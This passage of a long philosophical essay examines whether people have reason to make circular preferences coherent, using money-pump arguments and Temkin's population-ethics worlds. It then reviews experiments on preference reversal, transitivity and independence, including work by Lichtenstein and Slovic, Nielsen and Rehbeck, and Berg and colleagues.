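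Carlsmith now denies that someone can become coherent without giving anything up. He used to like the argument that coherence is free money, since one only has to stop paying for nothing. People who recommend coherence often argue this way, as though everyone were in the trader's position. Suppose someone with Mr. S.'s circular preferences is offered his three trades, with a one-dollar fee on the last. Refusing the first trade goes against her preference for C over A. Stopping at C goes against her preference for B over C, and stopping at B goes against her preference for A over B. She may care about each of these preferences more than she cares about a dollar.

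The dollar also doesn't tell her which preference to drop. Each of these rankings keeps two of the three:

- A ≻ B ≻ C gives up the preference for C over A.
- B ≻ C ≻ A gives up the preference for A over B.
- C ≻ A ≻ B gives up the preference for B over C.

All three would protect her from the dealer equally well. She could pick one at random, but this seems an odd way for the planner to decide whether a vast number of barely happy lives is better than a utopia.

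One response is to treat each preference as belonging to a part of the person with its own aims. If one part of the planner wants more total welfare and another wants more equality, they may waste resources working against each other, and a fixed exchange rate between welfare and equality could get each part more of what it wants. Carlsmith finds this way of thinking useful up to a point. But the planner's preference for A over B may be only a disposition to pick A when those are the two options, rather than a wish for as much A as possible. If so, getting more of A elsewhere does not make up for losing it.

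Like Mr. S., she has preferences that no set of utilities can fit, so it does not help to tell her that she would get more utility if she were coherent. She will have a utility function once she adopts one of the three rankings, but what counts as more utility will depend on which one she adopts. Telling her that rational people win fails for the same reason, since what counts as winning depends on what she values. Some people reply that she does have a utility function and would find it if she reflected for long enough. Carlsmith compares this to believing in a tree hidden inside the seed.

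This objection has limits. She prefers A to A⁻, so paying for nothing is a loss by her own standards, whether or not she has a utility function. Carlsmith grants that a man who stabs a pencil into his eye on a dare has made a mistake, even if his views about population are muddled. But she has no common scale for comparing a small, certain loss with the preference she would have to give up to avoid it.

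### Liking coherence for its own sake

Someone who isn't worried about losing money to a dealer may still have a reason to change, because she may just like her values to fit together. Carlsmith quotes the writer Nate Soares, who says he is built both to care more about people close to him and to care about impartiality. Soares adds that he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself.

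But a liking for coherence is one more thing for the planner to weigh against everything else she cares about. It might lead her to change her preferences about coffee and sugar, where she would give up little she cares about, and to keep her preferences about the three worlds. Moral philosophers usually treat consistency as a condition that any acceptable view has to meet, and a personal liking cannot explain why a view that fails this condition must be rejected. Carlsmith finds the liking rather weak next to suffering, death or the destruction of a utopia. One could accept this and treat transitivity as one value among others. The planner would then have a reason to change only if she shares the liking, and it would be a small one.

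### What nobody can opt into

Outright contradiction is different, because no amount of not caring makes it possible. Carlsmith uses three familiar claims as an example:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

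Each of the three claims seems plausible, but they cannot all be true. Someone who believes in moral truths will conclude that at least one is false. Someone who does not may be tempted to say that she does not mind being inconsistent, and so can keep all three.

Suppose she resolves to blame people who let nearby children drown, not to blame people who buy suits, and to blame either both groups or neither. Whatever she does will break at least one of these resolutions, just as she can't both buy a suit and not buy it. This is true however little she values consistency.

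She can go on asserting all three claims, as people often believe contradictory things, but she will still settle the question by how she acts. If she blames the first group and not the second, she is treating the two cases differently, whatever she says about them.

The planner's preferences are not like this, because she can act on each of them when offered only the two worlds it compares, and she can still do something when offered all three. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, explains why such preferences still look contradictory. When someone ranks F above G, G above H, and H above F, we automatically take the first two rankings to imply that she ranks F above H, which contradicts the third. But the planner can reject that inference, because it relies on transitivity and not on logic alone.

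People who say they don't care about consistency often mean, as Carlsmith notes, that they make exceptions to attractive principles or treat apparently similar cases differently. They are seldom defending a real contradiction, and they can make these exceptions and distinctions as long as they don't also claim to apply the principles without exception.

### Staying in World A

Scott Alexander expresses this refusal in his 2022 review of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He compares a moral philosopher to a mugger without a gun. The mugger gets you to agree that drowning kittens is worse than petting them, then proves that unless you hand over your wallet, you must allocate all the value in the world to geese.

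Alexander feels much the same about arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, and he isn't sure he wants to play "the philosophy game". If someone proved that his principles required him to let angry seagulls peck out his eyes, he would switch to other principles. If every system led to something terrible when extended to infinity, he would refuse to extend any of them that far. He can always keep World A, with its five billion extremely happy people.

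He then imagines that a friendly AI offers him twenty-eight changes to the world, each obviously better than the last, and that the twenty-eighth returns him to his original world with the seagulls at his eyes. He would ask where the series leads and turn down the first change. He admits that this will feel like giving something up, because the first change looks so much better.

If the person rejecting the argument really thinks that every change is an improvement and that the last world is worse than the first, his preferences form a loop. Refusing the first change makes sense if he expects to accept all the others. But he could apparently do better by accepting the first and refusing the second, and he does not say why he wouldn't. Perhaps he doubts that he would stop there, or suspects that the first change was not an improvement. If he suspects the latter, he is rejecting a premise,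 as other philosophers do.

In a later post that Carlsmith quotes, Alexander acknowledged that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else. He preferred to leave this part of population ethics vague until someone found rules that conflicted less with his intuitions, and he said that staying in World A satisfied those intuitions.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can make Alexander leave World A. If there are no moral truths apart from what people value, Alexander never has to replace a utopia with anything he likes less. Carlsmith also thinks that people who refuse to follow such arguments are often protecting themselves against ones they don't really believe but feel they ought to obey. That seems a healthy instinct. But choosing to stay in World A only works when World A is an option. If the additional people already exist, Alexander has to decide whether everyone should share equally with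 them, and he can't settle that by preferring World A.

A dealer would get no money from Alexander, who turns down every offer. If his preferences form a loop, Gustafsson would still call them irrational. Alexander could accept that label and ask why he should change his preferences.

### Agreeing with everything

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is about someone who accepts a proof's premises but not its conclusion. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this, has him write it down as a third premise, and asks why it must now accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise, that if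 the first three are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise grants that too. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

The usual lesson is that being willing to draw a conclusion is different from accepting another premise. The planner can frustrate Gustafsson in the same way. She agrees that her preferences are irrational. When he tells her that people ought to drop irrational preferences, she agrees with that too, but keeps hers. He could add that anyone who accepts both claims ought to drop the preferences, but she can accept this as well and still not drop them.

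In a 1997 essay on moral scepticism, the philosopher James Dreier used the tortoise argument to defend one rule of practical reason. Jollimore discusses his defence in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005). Under Dreier's means/ends rule, if you desire something and believe that an act will get it for you, you ought to do the act. Suppose a woman wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep her dry, but isn't at all moved to take one. We might try to give her a further desire to follow the rule, but that desire could lead her to take the umbrella only if she already acted on her desires as the rule describes. Dreier thinks this gives the rule a special status, because nobody could have practical reasons without it. A person can, by contrast, reject the demands of morality and still act for reasons.

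Transitivity does not seem to have this status. When the planner can have A+ instead of A, she takes it, so her preferences lead her to act just as they should. She is also good at finding means to her ends. The Upfront Money Pump works on her because she predicts what she would choose later and pays to avoid the result. A person with a preferential gap between two careers gets no guidance from her preferences even with only two options, yet she can still choose and act. The planner can do the same, even if her preferences give her no guidance when all three worlds are available. Dreier's argument supports the rule that takes people from a preference to a choice, and someone with cyclic preferences can follow that rule perfectly.

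Even the means/ends rule is controversial. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that we are required to take the means to our ends only if there are also principles that tell us which ends to adopt. If she is right, the planner cannot reject every demand except effectiveness.

In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay says that a genuine norm must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can also violate. He finds no version of the instrumental norm that passes both tests. Donald Hubin discusses a similar worry in *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*. Some critics think that a theory which just tells people to pursue what they desire has no more authority than a king in a story by Saint-Exupéry. Nobody ever disobeys the king, because he orders only what would happen anyway, but he has no real authority.

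Finlay's two tests are also difficult for coherence requirements to meet. A rule against both buying a suit and not buying it fails one test because nobody can violate it. The planner can violate transitivity, but then she can ask why we should expect her to follow it.

### Is there any reason to be coherent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether someone has reason to hold an attitude from whether that attitude coheres with her other attitudes. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence matters in its own right.

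According to Daoust (2020), Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no reason to be consistent, and that what matters when we form beliefs is getting at the truth. Suppose a detective believes both that the butler is guilty and that he is innocent. If the evidence shows that he is guilty, it gives her sufficient reason to stop believing that he is innocent. The conflict between her beliefs gives her no additional reason. Similarly, if the planner has underestimated the importance of equality, that may be a reason to stop ranking A+ above A, because A+ is the only one of the three worlds where some people are much better off than others. She would have the same reason even if she had never noticed the loop in her rankings.

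Kolodny also tries to explain why we still feel that we must be coherent. Take a man who believes he ought to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go. He already thinks there are good reasons to go, and Kolodny holds that the pressure he feels comes from those apparent reasons, not from a separate rule against such mismatches. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that this explanation fails, and sketches an alternative that gives rationality a genuine normative role. Kolodny's explanation is harder to apply to the planner. The man thinks he should intend to go, but she may think that all three of her preferences are well supported. If the loop still bothers her, it may be because she also believes that "better than" is transitive.

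John Broome is inclined to the opposite view but has no proof. Broome (2007) found no satisfactory argument that we have a reason to do what rationality requires. He considered and rejected the suggestion that being rational helps people achieve things they ought to achieve. In the planner's case, a habit that usually helps people may do nothing for her if her loop never leaves her worse off. Broome returned to the question in a 2013 book. Daoust reports that he is convinced that requirements of coherence are normative but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this. His conviction alone gives the planner no reason to change.

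The question would be easy if being rational just meant responding correctly to reasons, since there would then obviously be reason to be rational. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) makes this point and adds that many philosophers have given up this traditional view, partly because people can seem irrational merely because their attitudes clash. Kiesewetter defends a version of the view on which anyone whose attitudes clash must be going against her reasons somewhere. For the planner, this would mean that at least one of her three preferences is mistaken. But that follows only if reasons never favour A+ over A, Z over A+ and A over Z all at once. Temkin thinks they might, in which case all three preferences could be correct responses.

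Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) gives a fuller defence of coherence. Worsnip argues that we have reasons to be coherent, and that these are reasons to exclude incoherent combinations of attitudes from deliberation, so that we consider which attitude to give up rather than whether to give one up. If the planner merely liked coherence, she would have to weigh that wish against the welfare of a million people. On Worsnip's view she does not, because she rules out incoherent packages of preferences before comparing the rest.

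Someone who rejects the argument can still ask whether her preferences are incoherent. On Worsnip's test, roughly, attitudes are incoherent if it is part of having them that a person who saw them all clearly at the same time would be disposed to revise at least one. Most of us could not calmly believe that it is raining and that it is not raining while attending to both beliefs. But Carlsmith's imaginary opponent looks at her whole loop of three preferences and keeps it. A defender of coherence could say that she isn't looking properly, or that she doesn't really have all three preferences. She would probably want to know what evidence could ever show otherwise.

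### If there are moral truths

Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people value or would value. Realists, who believe there are such truths, have a simpler reason to care about the planner's loop, even if no dealer exploits it. If "better than" is transitive, at least one of her three judgements is false, and people generally want to get rid of false beliefs.

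Probabilities show roughly how much she has to change. If three claims cannot all be true, the chances that they are false must add up to at least 100%, so her confidence in the three can add up to no more than 200%. If she is 90% confident in each, her total is 270%, and she has to give up at least 70 percentage points. She could reduce all three by about the same amount, or cut one to 20% and leave the others alone, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which she should do.

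According to Carlsmith, realists usually treat intuitions about particular cases as imperfect evidence, look for general principles that fit most of them, and accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simpler principles, as a scientist does when drawing a curve through scattered data. He wonders why intuitions should be evidence of moral truths at all. He also points out that this method makes little sense for anti-realists, who have no independent truth for the curve to approximate. They could do whatever seems right in each case, which would fit their intuitions perfectly.

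Some of Carlsmith's realist friends tell him that if they became anti-realists, they would lose interest in consistency and transitivity and stop accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which they accept only because they think it is true. This suggests that a realist's reason to be consistent lasts only as long as they believe in realism, although someone who is unsure may still have some reason to look for mistakes. One reader replied to Carlsmith's essay that anti-realists should do ethics "because they might be wrong".

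Doing whatever seems right in each case also won't correct someone whose intuitions are bad. As Carlsmith says, a slaveholder could have defended himself by saying that he did what seemed right to him. Realists can explain what is wrong with the slaveholder's intuitions by saying that they are false. Carlsmith thinks anti-realists have a harder time explaining it, and he does not try to solve this problem for them.

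### Knowing what one is doing

Carlsmith's own proposal, in the follow-up essay, is that systematic ethics helps people to know what they are doing and take responsibility for it. Part of this is finding out which combinations of values are possible. He imagines that the woman who makes all three judgements about the worlds believes she has no circular preferences. She later hears people argue that the lives of future generations matter enormously, and dismisses this because it might lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. She recommends her own view instead, which she remembers as having no uncomfortable implications, but she has never had such a view, and her listeners are now mistaken as well.

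When Carlsmith considers these principles, he first tries just to notice that he cannot have everything he wants, without deciding what to drop. He reports that this made him feel freer and let him see doubts he had missed. None of the principles now seems obvious to him.

People can also be wrong about what they already value. A friend of Carlsmith's used to be closer to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the total amount of welfare, and now says that ethics is "a big mess". Carlsmith sympathizes, but he thinks the friend has lost some self-knowledge. A total utilitarian can say exactly what she is working for. Someone who appeals to common sense may not know what her choices promote overall, or which people and institutions gave her those ideas. Common sense may well be wise, but she can't endorse it until she knows what it is. Other people make the opposite mistake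 and are sure of a principle they don't follow. A slave owner who declares that he treats all men equally has a false belief about himself. Pointing out the inconsistency doesn't free the slaves, but he can no longer keep that belief.

The last part of the proposal is about choosing what to value. Carlsmith imagines someone eating pork chops who is horrified to hear that a man keeps his dog in a cramped crate before killing and eating it. She knows that farmers keep pigs in similar conditions, but feels very little for them. She wonders whether soft fur explains the difference, but she is also horrified when she imagines a hippo in a crate. After more examples, she concludes that she responds to the animals her culture treats as important. She would have gone along with a culture that cherished pigs and brutalized dogs.

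A realist might call this a bias. An anti-realist cannot say so as easily, since all her feelings have some cause. But she can now ask whether she wants to be a person who cares about whichever animals her culture favours. She may look at the pig again and find that she does care. Even if she still feels nothing, she can stop eating pork because the pig suffers. Carlsmith thinks she would then care about the pig, since people's choices partly determine what they value.

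No dealer could exploit her feelings about dogs and pigs, because they do not form a loop. So this kind of self-examination covers much more than the axioms of expected utility theory. It is also less strict, since the planner could examine her three judgements, understand exactly how they conflict, and keep them all. Carlsmith says that people should not distort themselves to become easier to describe. He also admits that he faces the same question he put to everyone else, which is how much self-knowledge is worth when it competes with jogging, public speaking and everything else. He values it highly.

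The planner does have a particular reason to worry about responsibility. If she compares two worlds, keeps the one she prefers, and then compares it with the third, the order of the comparisons determines which world she ends up with, as it does for Temkin's car buyer.

| First comparison | Winner | Compared with | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | A+ | Z | Z |
| A or Z | A | A+ | A+ |
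| A+ or Z | Z | A | A |

If she looks ahead before making the first comparison, the three orders lead to A, Z and A+ respectively. So whoever arranges the comparisons can lead her to any of the three worlds, whether or not she looks ahead, and without charging her a fee. She could prevent this by deciding in advance which world she would choose from all three and sticking to it. But unless she does something like this, the person who sets the order has more say over the result than she does, which should bother someone who wants to take responsibility for what she brings about.

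### Whom each reason can move

The easiest person to persuade is someone who has the planner's preferences but denies that they are circular. Her denial is false, and we can show her this without appealing to money or rationality. She may then decide to keep the preferences, but she has to stop denying that they are circular.

The prospect of losing money should persuade people who, like the currency trader, trade often and do not much care which preference they give up. It has little effect on someone who rarely meets a dealer and cares deeply about every preference in the loop. People who already value coherence will want to remove the loop, but they may reasonably keep it if removing it would mean giving up too much.

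Gustafsson's argument that circular preferences are irrational has most force for people who already want to be rational and accept his premises, including the one about which options count. They may not have known that this aim rules out circular preferences. A realist who thinks that "better than" is transitive has a reason to change even if she doubts the money-pump argument, while a realist who agrees with Temkin does not. Anti-realists who want to understand and answer for their choices have reason to examine their circular preferences, and to change them if they find that other people are deciding for them.

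The literature on money pumps seems unlikely to persuade someone who sees that her preferences form a loop but believes in no moral truths, seldom meets a dealer, and doesn't mind that the order of her options decides what she gets. But we can still talk to her about the worlds she is comparing. She might come to think that a million people at welfare level 1 have worse lives than she had supposed, and stop preferring A+ to A. That would remove the loop, though she would have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to coherence.

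## What do people do when shown that their choices conflict?

Unlike the imaginary planner who keeps her loop, the statistician Leonard Savage changed his conflicting choices. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais asked him to choose between some lotteries, and his answers violated independence, which his own theory required. After thinking it over, Savage revised his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error. Experimenters have since tried to find out how many people would do the same.

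### Arguing with the subjects

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a pair of Allais's choices. Each person then read an argument for answering the other way. Those who had obeyed independence read a defence of Allais, and those who had violated it read a defence of Savage. When they chose again, the most common response was still to violate independence. But the prizes were imaginary, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

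Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people, who earned about €13 each, depending on their choices. Before reading the arguments, 60 of them violated independence. Afterwards 61 did, though many had changed sides. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 violators (53%), while Allais's persuaded 31 of the 87 who had obeyed independence (36%).

One argument persuaded more people than the other. This counts against the idea that people were only deferring to the experimenter, since the two arguments should then have persuaded about equally many, though the two groups may also have differed in how careful they were at the start. Before the arguments, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais. The arguments seem to have removed many careless answers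 and left more people with a view they could give a reason for, often Allais's.

### Letting people choose the rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and did not argue with them. The rule for transitivity, for example, was that if a subject chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. If she rejected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. Her answer could affect her pay, and subjects earned an average of about $14 for an hour.

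About 85% of the students accepted each of six standard rules, including 83% for both transitivity and independence. To check whether students would accept any rule at all, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would be given C over A. Only about one student in ten accepted a typical reversed rule.

The students then made 33 choices between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to catch violations. Of the students who had accepted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once, and 75% of those who had accepted independence violated that rule at least once. Students who had accepted a rule were no better at following it than those who had rejected it.

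Finally, each student saw the rule side by side with the choices that broke it. Students could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. There were 468 conflicts across the six standard rules. Students changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of them, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. These percentages differed greatly between rules.

| Rule accepted | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
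|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Transitivity, reversed | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, reversed | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Independence, reversed (online) | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Pressure from the experimenter cannot easily explain the results for transitivity. The screens used the same neutral wording for both versions of the rule, but students usually changed their choices to fit the sensible version and never to fit the reversed one. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large.

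The evidence for independence is much weaker. In the online study, 500 people received $7 each, and one in ten also got a bonus that depended on a decision they had made. People who had accepted the reversed rule changed their choices to fit it exactly as often as those who had accepted the real one. Some people apparently follow whatever rule they have agreed to. Others were probably confused, since people who did badly on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept the reversed rule.

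People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers, were not especially likely to keep the independence rule either. Those with above-average scores dropped the rule in 30% of conflicts and changed their choices in 27%. Those with below-average scores dropped it in 17% and changed their choices in 36%.

Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired, even if the conflicts bothered them. Students in the main experiment left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a version where it cost $1 to reject a rule, so that people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to deal with, the share left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

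Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person would abandon it after understanding what the rule and the choices imply. By this definition, most violations of transitivity in their experiment were mistakes. But these students had already said that they wanted their choices to be transitive. They resemble the easiest person to persuade, the woman who denies having circular preferences and then finds that she has them. The experiment gives little evidence about someone who would have rejected the rule at the start.

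### An interview about two bets

Most experiments with real money pumps use a pattern called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They offered people a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

In a transcript by Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein questions one of these people, a male college student. His safe bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. His long shot gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. On average the bets were worth almost the same, about 386 and 385 points. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points, and his latest price for the long shot was 550.

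She told him that this was irrational, but he was unmoved. She then took him through a money pump. He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell the safe bet back for 401. He noticed at once that he was losing. The trades left him 149 points down, and she could have repeated them.

He laughed and agreed that the pattern "ain't so good". But when Lichtenstein asked what he would change, he could not find anything. To escape the pump by changing only his price for the long shot, he would have had to lower it to 399 or less, and he said he would not really sell the bet for that. He also would not be happier playing it than playing the safe bet. Lichtenstein gave up, saying that she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him. He promised only to think about it, although experimenters rarely apply this much pressure.

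### Trading people in a circle

No points changed hands in that interview, and economists suspected that people would be more careful when they had something to lose. Grether and Plott therefore repeated the bets in 1979, hoping to discredit the finding. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003), a review of these experiments, reports that 56% of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices the person had put on the bets when subjects received a fixed $7, and 70% did when they played for real money.

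In 1985 Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien added a money pump. Their subjects chose between six pairs of bets, priced all twelve, and then repeated both tasks. One group had agreed that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers, but did not know what trades would follow. If a woman in this group had chosen the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenter sold her the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safe bet, and bought the safe bet back for $3. She ended up with the same bets as before and $2 less.

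| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is what a person loses in one round of trading. Multiplying the averages suggests that people in the second group lost roughly $8 each in the first run, about as much as the $7 they started with, and just under $3 in the second run.

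Braga concludes that exploitation made people less inconsistent. The exploited group did improve more than the other group, but it began with more reversals, and the two groups reversed almost equally often in the second run. After losing money, the average person still reversed on more than one pair in six.

Chu and Chu (1990) made it easier for people to see that reversals lose money. They showed each of 83 people one pair of bets at a time and traded against any reversal immediately, repeating the same pair until the person's answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

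Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since the number of people who reversed fell from 29 on the first pair to 16 on the second and 7 on the third. Losing money may also have helped, because only one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed on the third pair, compared with six of the 43 who had not.

Braga points out that nobody in this experiment ever played a bet, so people could avoid all losses by giving any prices that matched their stated choices, whichever bets they really preferred. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people can learn to avoid a pump, but not of whether their preferences change.

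### Whether the lesson carries over

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether being money-pumped affects people's other choices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, report that people who had been pumped were also more consistent about imaginary lotteries over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could take money from them. They became more consistent mostly by lowering their prices for long shots. In a follow-up, Cherry and Shogren got similar results just by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, which suggests that at least part of the change comes from understanding the pump rather than losing money to it.

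Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn the same lesson in ordinary life. They note that transparent money pumps outside the laboratory occur mostly in confidence tricks, which people guard against with simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Professional traders exploit inconsistent prices, but consumers feel the effects only indirectly.

Markets might still teach consistency in other ways. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people sell the same bets in repeated auctions. Braga reports that in one type of auction with real money, 75% of those who chose the safe bet at first priced the long shot higher, but only 28% did by the fifth round. However, among those who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safe bet higher rose from 8% to 33%. Loomes and colleagues suspect that sellers were partly copying earlier market prices. In their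 own experiment, which controlled for this, repeated trading did not make preference reversals less common.

### Prices or preferences?

A person who reverses her preference can be money-pumped without having circular preferences, because she may just be bad at pricing bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested for circular preferences by offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of money that lay between their prices for the two bets. Someone with circular preferences should choose the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot.

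Braga reports that only 10% of the 620 relevant cases showed the loop. In 65.5%, people took the money over both bets, although they had just priced the long shot above that sum. Tversky and colleagues explain that a price is an amount of money, so people who are asked for one give too much weight to the size of the prize. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz go further in *Preference Reversals*, arguing that when people have good reason to state their true prices, stable preferences with some random error fit the data as well as any model could.

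Most people in these experiments were therefore more like the currency trader with inconsistent prices than like Mr. S. They could lower a price without giving up anything they cared about. Lichtenstein's student, the one who would not change, may have been an exception, since he meant his price and his choice equally seriously.

### How common are circular preferences?

In 1969 Tversky reported what looked like clear examples of cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, in which each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Some people usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance between gambles from opposite ends of the range. Tversky had selected his eight subjects from a group of eighteen because they showed signs of this pattern, so the experiment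 could show that such people exist but not how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed even this in 2011. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and objected to inferring that a person's preferences form a loop from what he usually chooses. Suppose someone's ranking of three gambles changes from day to day among A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each equally often. He will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. His usual choices form a loop, like the votes of the democrat's three groups of citizens, but his preferences on any given day are transitive. They found that much of the data fitted changing rankings of this kind.

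This matters for money pumps, which require preferences that stay the same. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) say that someone who violates transitivity systematically could be turned into a money pump. But the reanalysis does not prove that the loops were absent. If someone had a fixed loop of preferences but chose against each one by mistake 40% of the time, changing rankings could also explain their choices.

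If people's choices formed loops only by mistake, loops in one direction should be about as common as loops in the other. Braga describes four experiments from around 1990 in which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden asked 576 people to choose between a long shot, a safer bet and a sure sum, two at a time. Of 1,856 sets of three choices, 13.9% formed a loop in the direction their theory of regret predicted, and 2.9% formed one in the other.

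On that theory, people choose partly by imagining how they would feel if the other option had turned out better. For example, a long shot might pay £18 on tickets 1–30, and a safer bet £8 on tickets 1–60. If both appear in one table, people can easily see that ticket 45 pays £8 on the safer bet and nothing on the long shot. When Starmer and Sugden showed each bet on its own strip, the predicted loops became less frequent but did not disappear. So some people do seem to have circular preferences about lotteries in a minority of cases, partly because of how the experimenter displays the bets.

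### Trading civilians for soldiers

Moral judgements might be less coherent than choices between bets, since people often say that they cannot weigh one life against another. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) repeatedly gave people a wartime dilemma in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers. Unlike in most trolley problems, people could choose to sacrifice some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers.

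Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against a standard from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. We assume that a person ranks the option she picks at least as high as any other that was available, and that saving more of both groups is better. Her answers meet the standard only if these rankings don't form a loop.

An invented example shows how a person's choices could conflict. In one dilemma, 100 civilians and 200 soldiers are in danger, and each civilian sacrificed saves two soldiers. The person chooses to save 90 civilians and 20 soldiers. In a second dilemma, 200 civilians and 100 soldiers are in danger, and every two civilians sacrificed save one soldier. She chooses to save 20 civilians and 90 soldiers. But in the first dilemma she turned down saving 50 civilians and 100 soldiers, which is more of both than she saved in the second. In the second she turned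 down saving 100 civilians and 50 soldiers, which is more of both than she saved in the first. Her choices therefore imply that each outcome she chose is better than the other.

Guzmán and colleagues found that many people in the study chose compromises, and that these people's judgements satisfied the axiom. The psychologist Joshua Greene replied that his theory, which explains moral judgement by two mental processes, also allows people to compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that this misses their main point: his theory cannot explain compromises that are also coherent. The dispute is about how the mind produces these judgements, and resolving it would not show how many civilians it is right to sacrifice. Someone who refused to sacrifice any civilian in any dilemma would also satisfy the axiom.

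The wartime study also made it fairly easy to be coherent, because only two numbers varied and the subjects could see both. Temkin's questions about torture and mosquito bites are harder, and almost everyone he asked gave conflicting answers, although he did not take them through every intermediate step. The wartime study also provides little evidence about preferential gaps, because a subject who thought that civilians and soldiers were incomparable still had to choose. If she followed a consistent rule of thumb, her answers would look like those of someone with complete preferences.

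### Should the subjects decide?

Some decision theorists think experiments like these can show what rationality requires. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposes confronting people with their choices and seeing whether they regret them. On his view, if people understand Savage's argument and still violate independence, that is evidence that rationality does not require independence. The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that normative theory should come from philosophical argument alone, because a standard based on how people behave is a poor guide to where they go wrong.

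Gustafsson's argument does not depend on how many people accept it. Chu and Chu's subjects stopped paying and Lichtenstein's student refused to change his mind, but neither result affects whether the argument's premises are true. Agreement in an experiment also proves little about reasons, since people may revise a choice to please the experimenter or leave a conflict unresolved because they want to leave.

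The experiments do bear on predictions about what people will do. Worsnip's test, for example, is whether a person who saw her attitudes clearly together would be disposed to revise at least one. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students saw the rule and their choices on a single screen, and they left unrevised 17% of their conflicts with transitivity and 47% of their conflicts with independence. Perhaps they did not see the conflicts clearly, but that explanation is less plausible for a student who followed every step of the pump, named his loss before the interviewer did, and still preferred the safe bet.

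## Does coherence show that a set of values is good?

Lichtenstein's student could have escaped the money pump by pricing his long shot at 399 points. His preferences would then have been coherent, but he would have thought the price was wrong. So a person can become coherent without getting their values right, though coherence might be a step in that direction. To judge how much it helps, we first need to be able to tell a coherent person from an incoherent one, and that depends on how we describe the things they choose between.

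### When are two outcomes the same?

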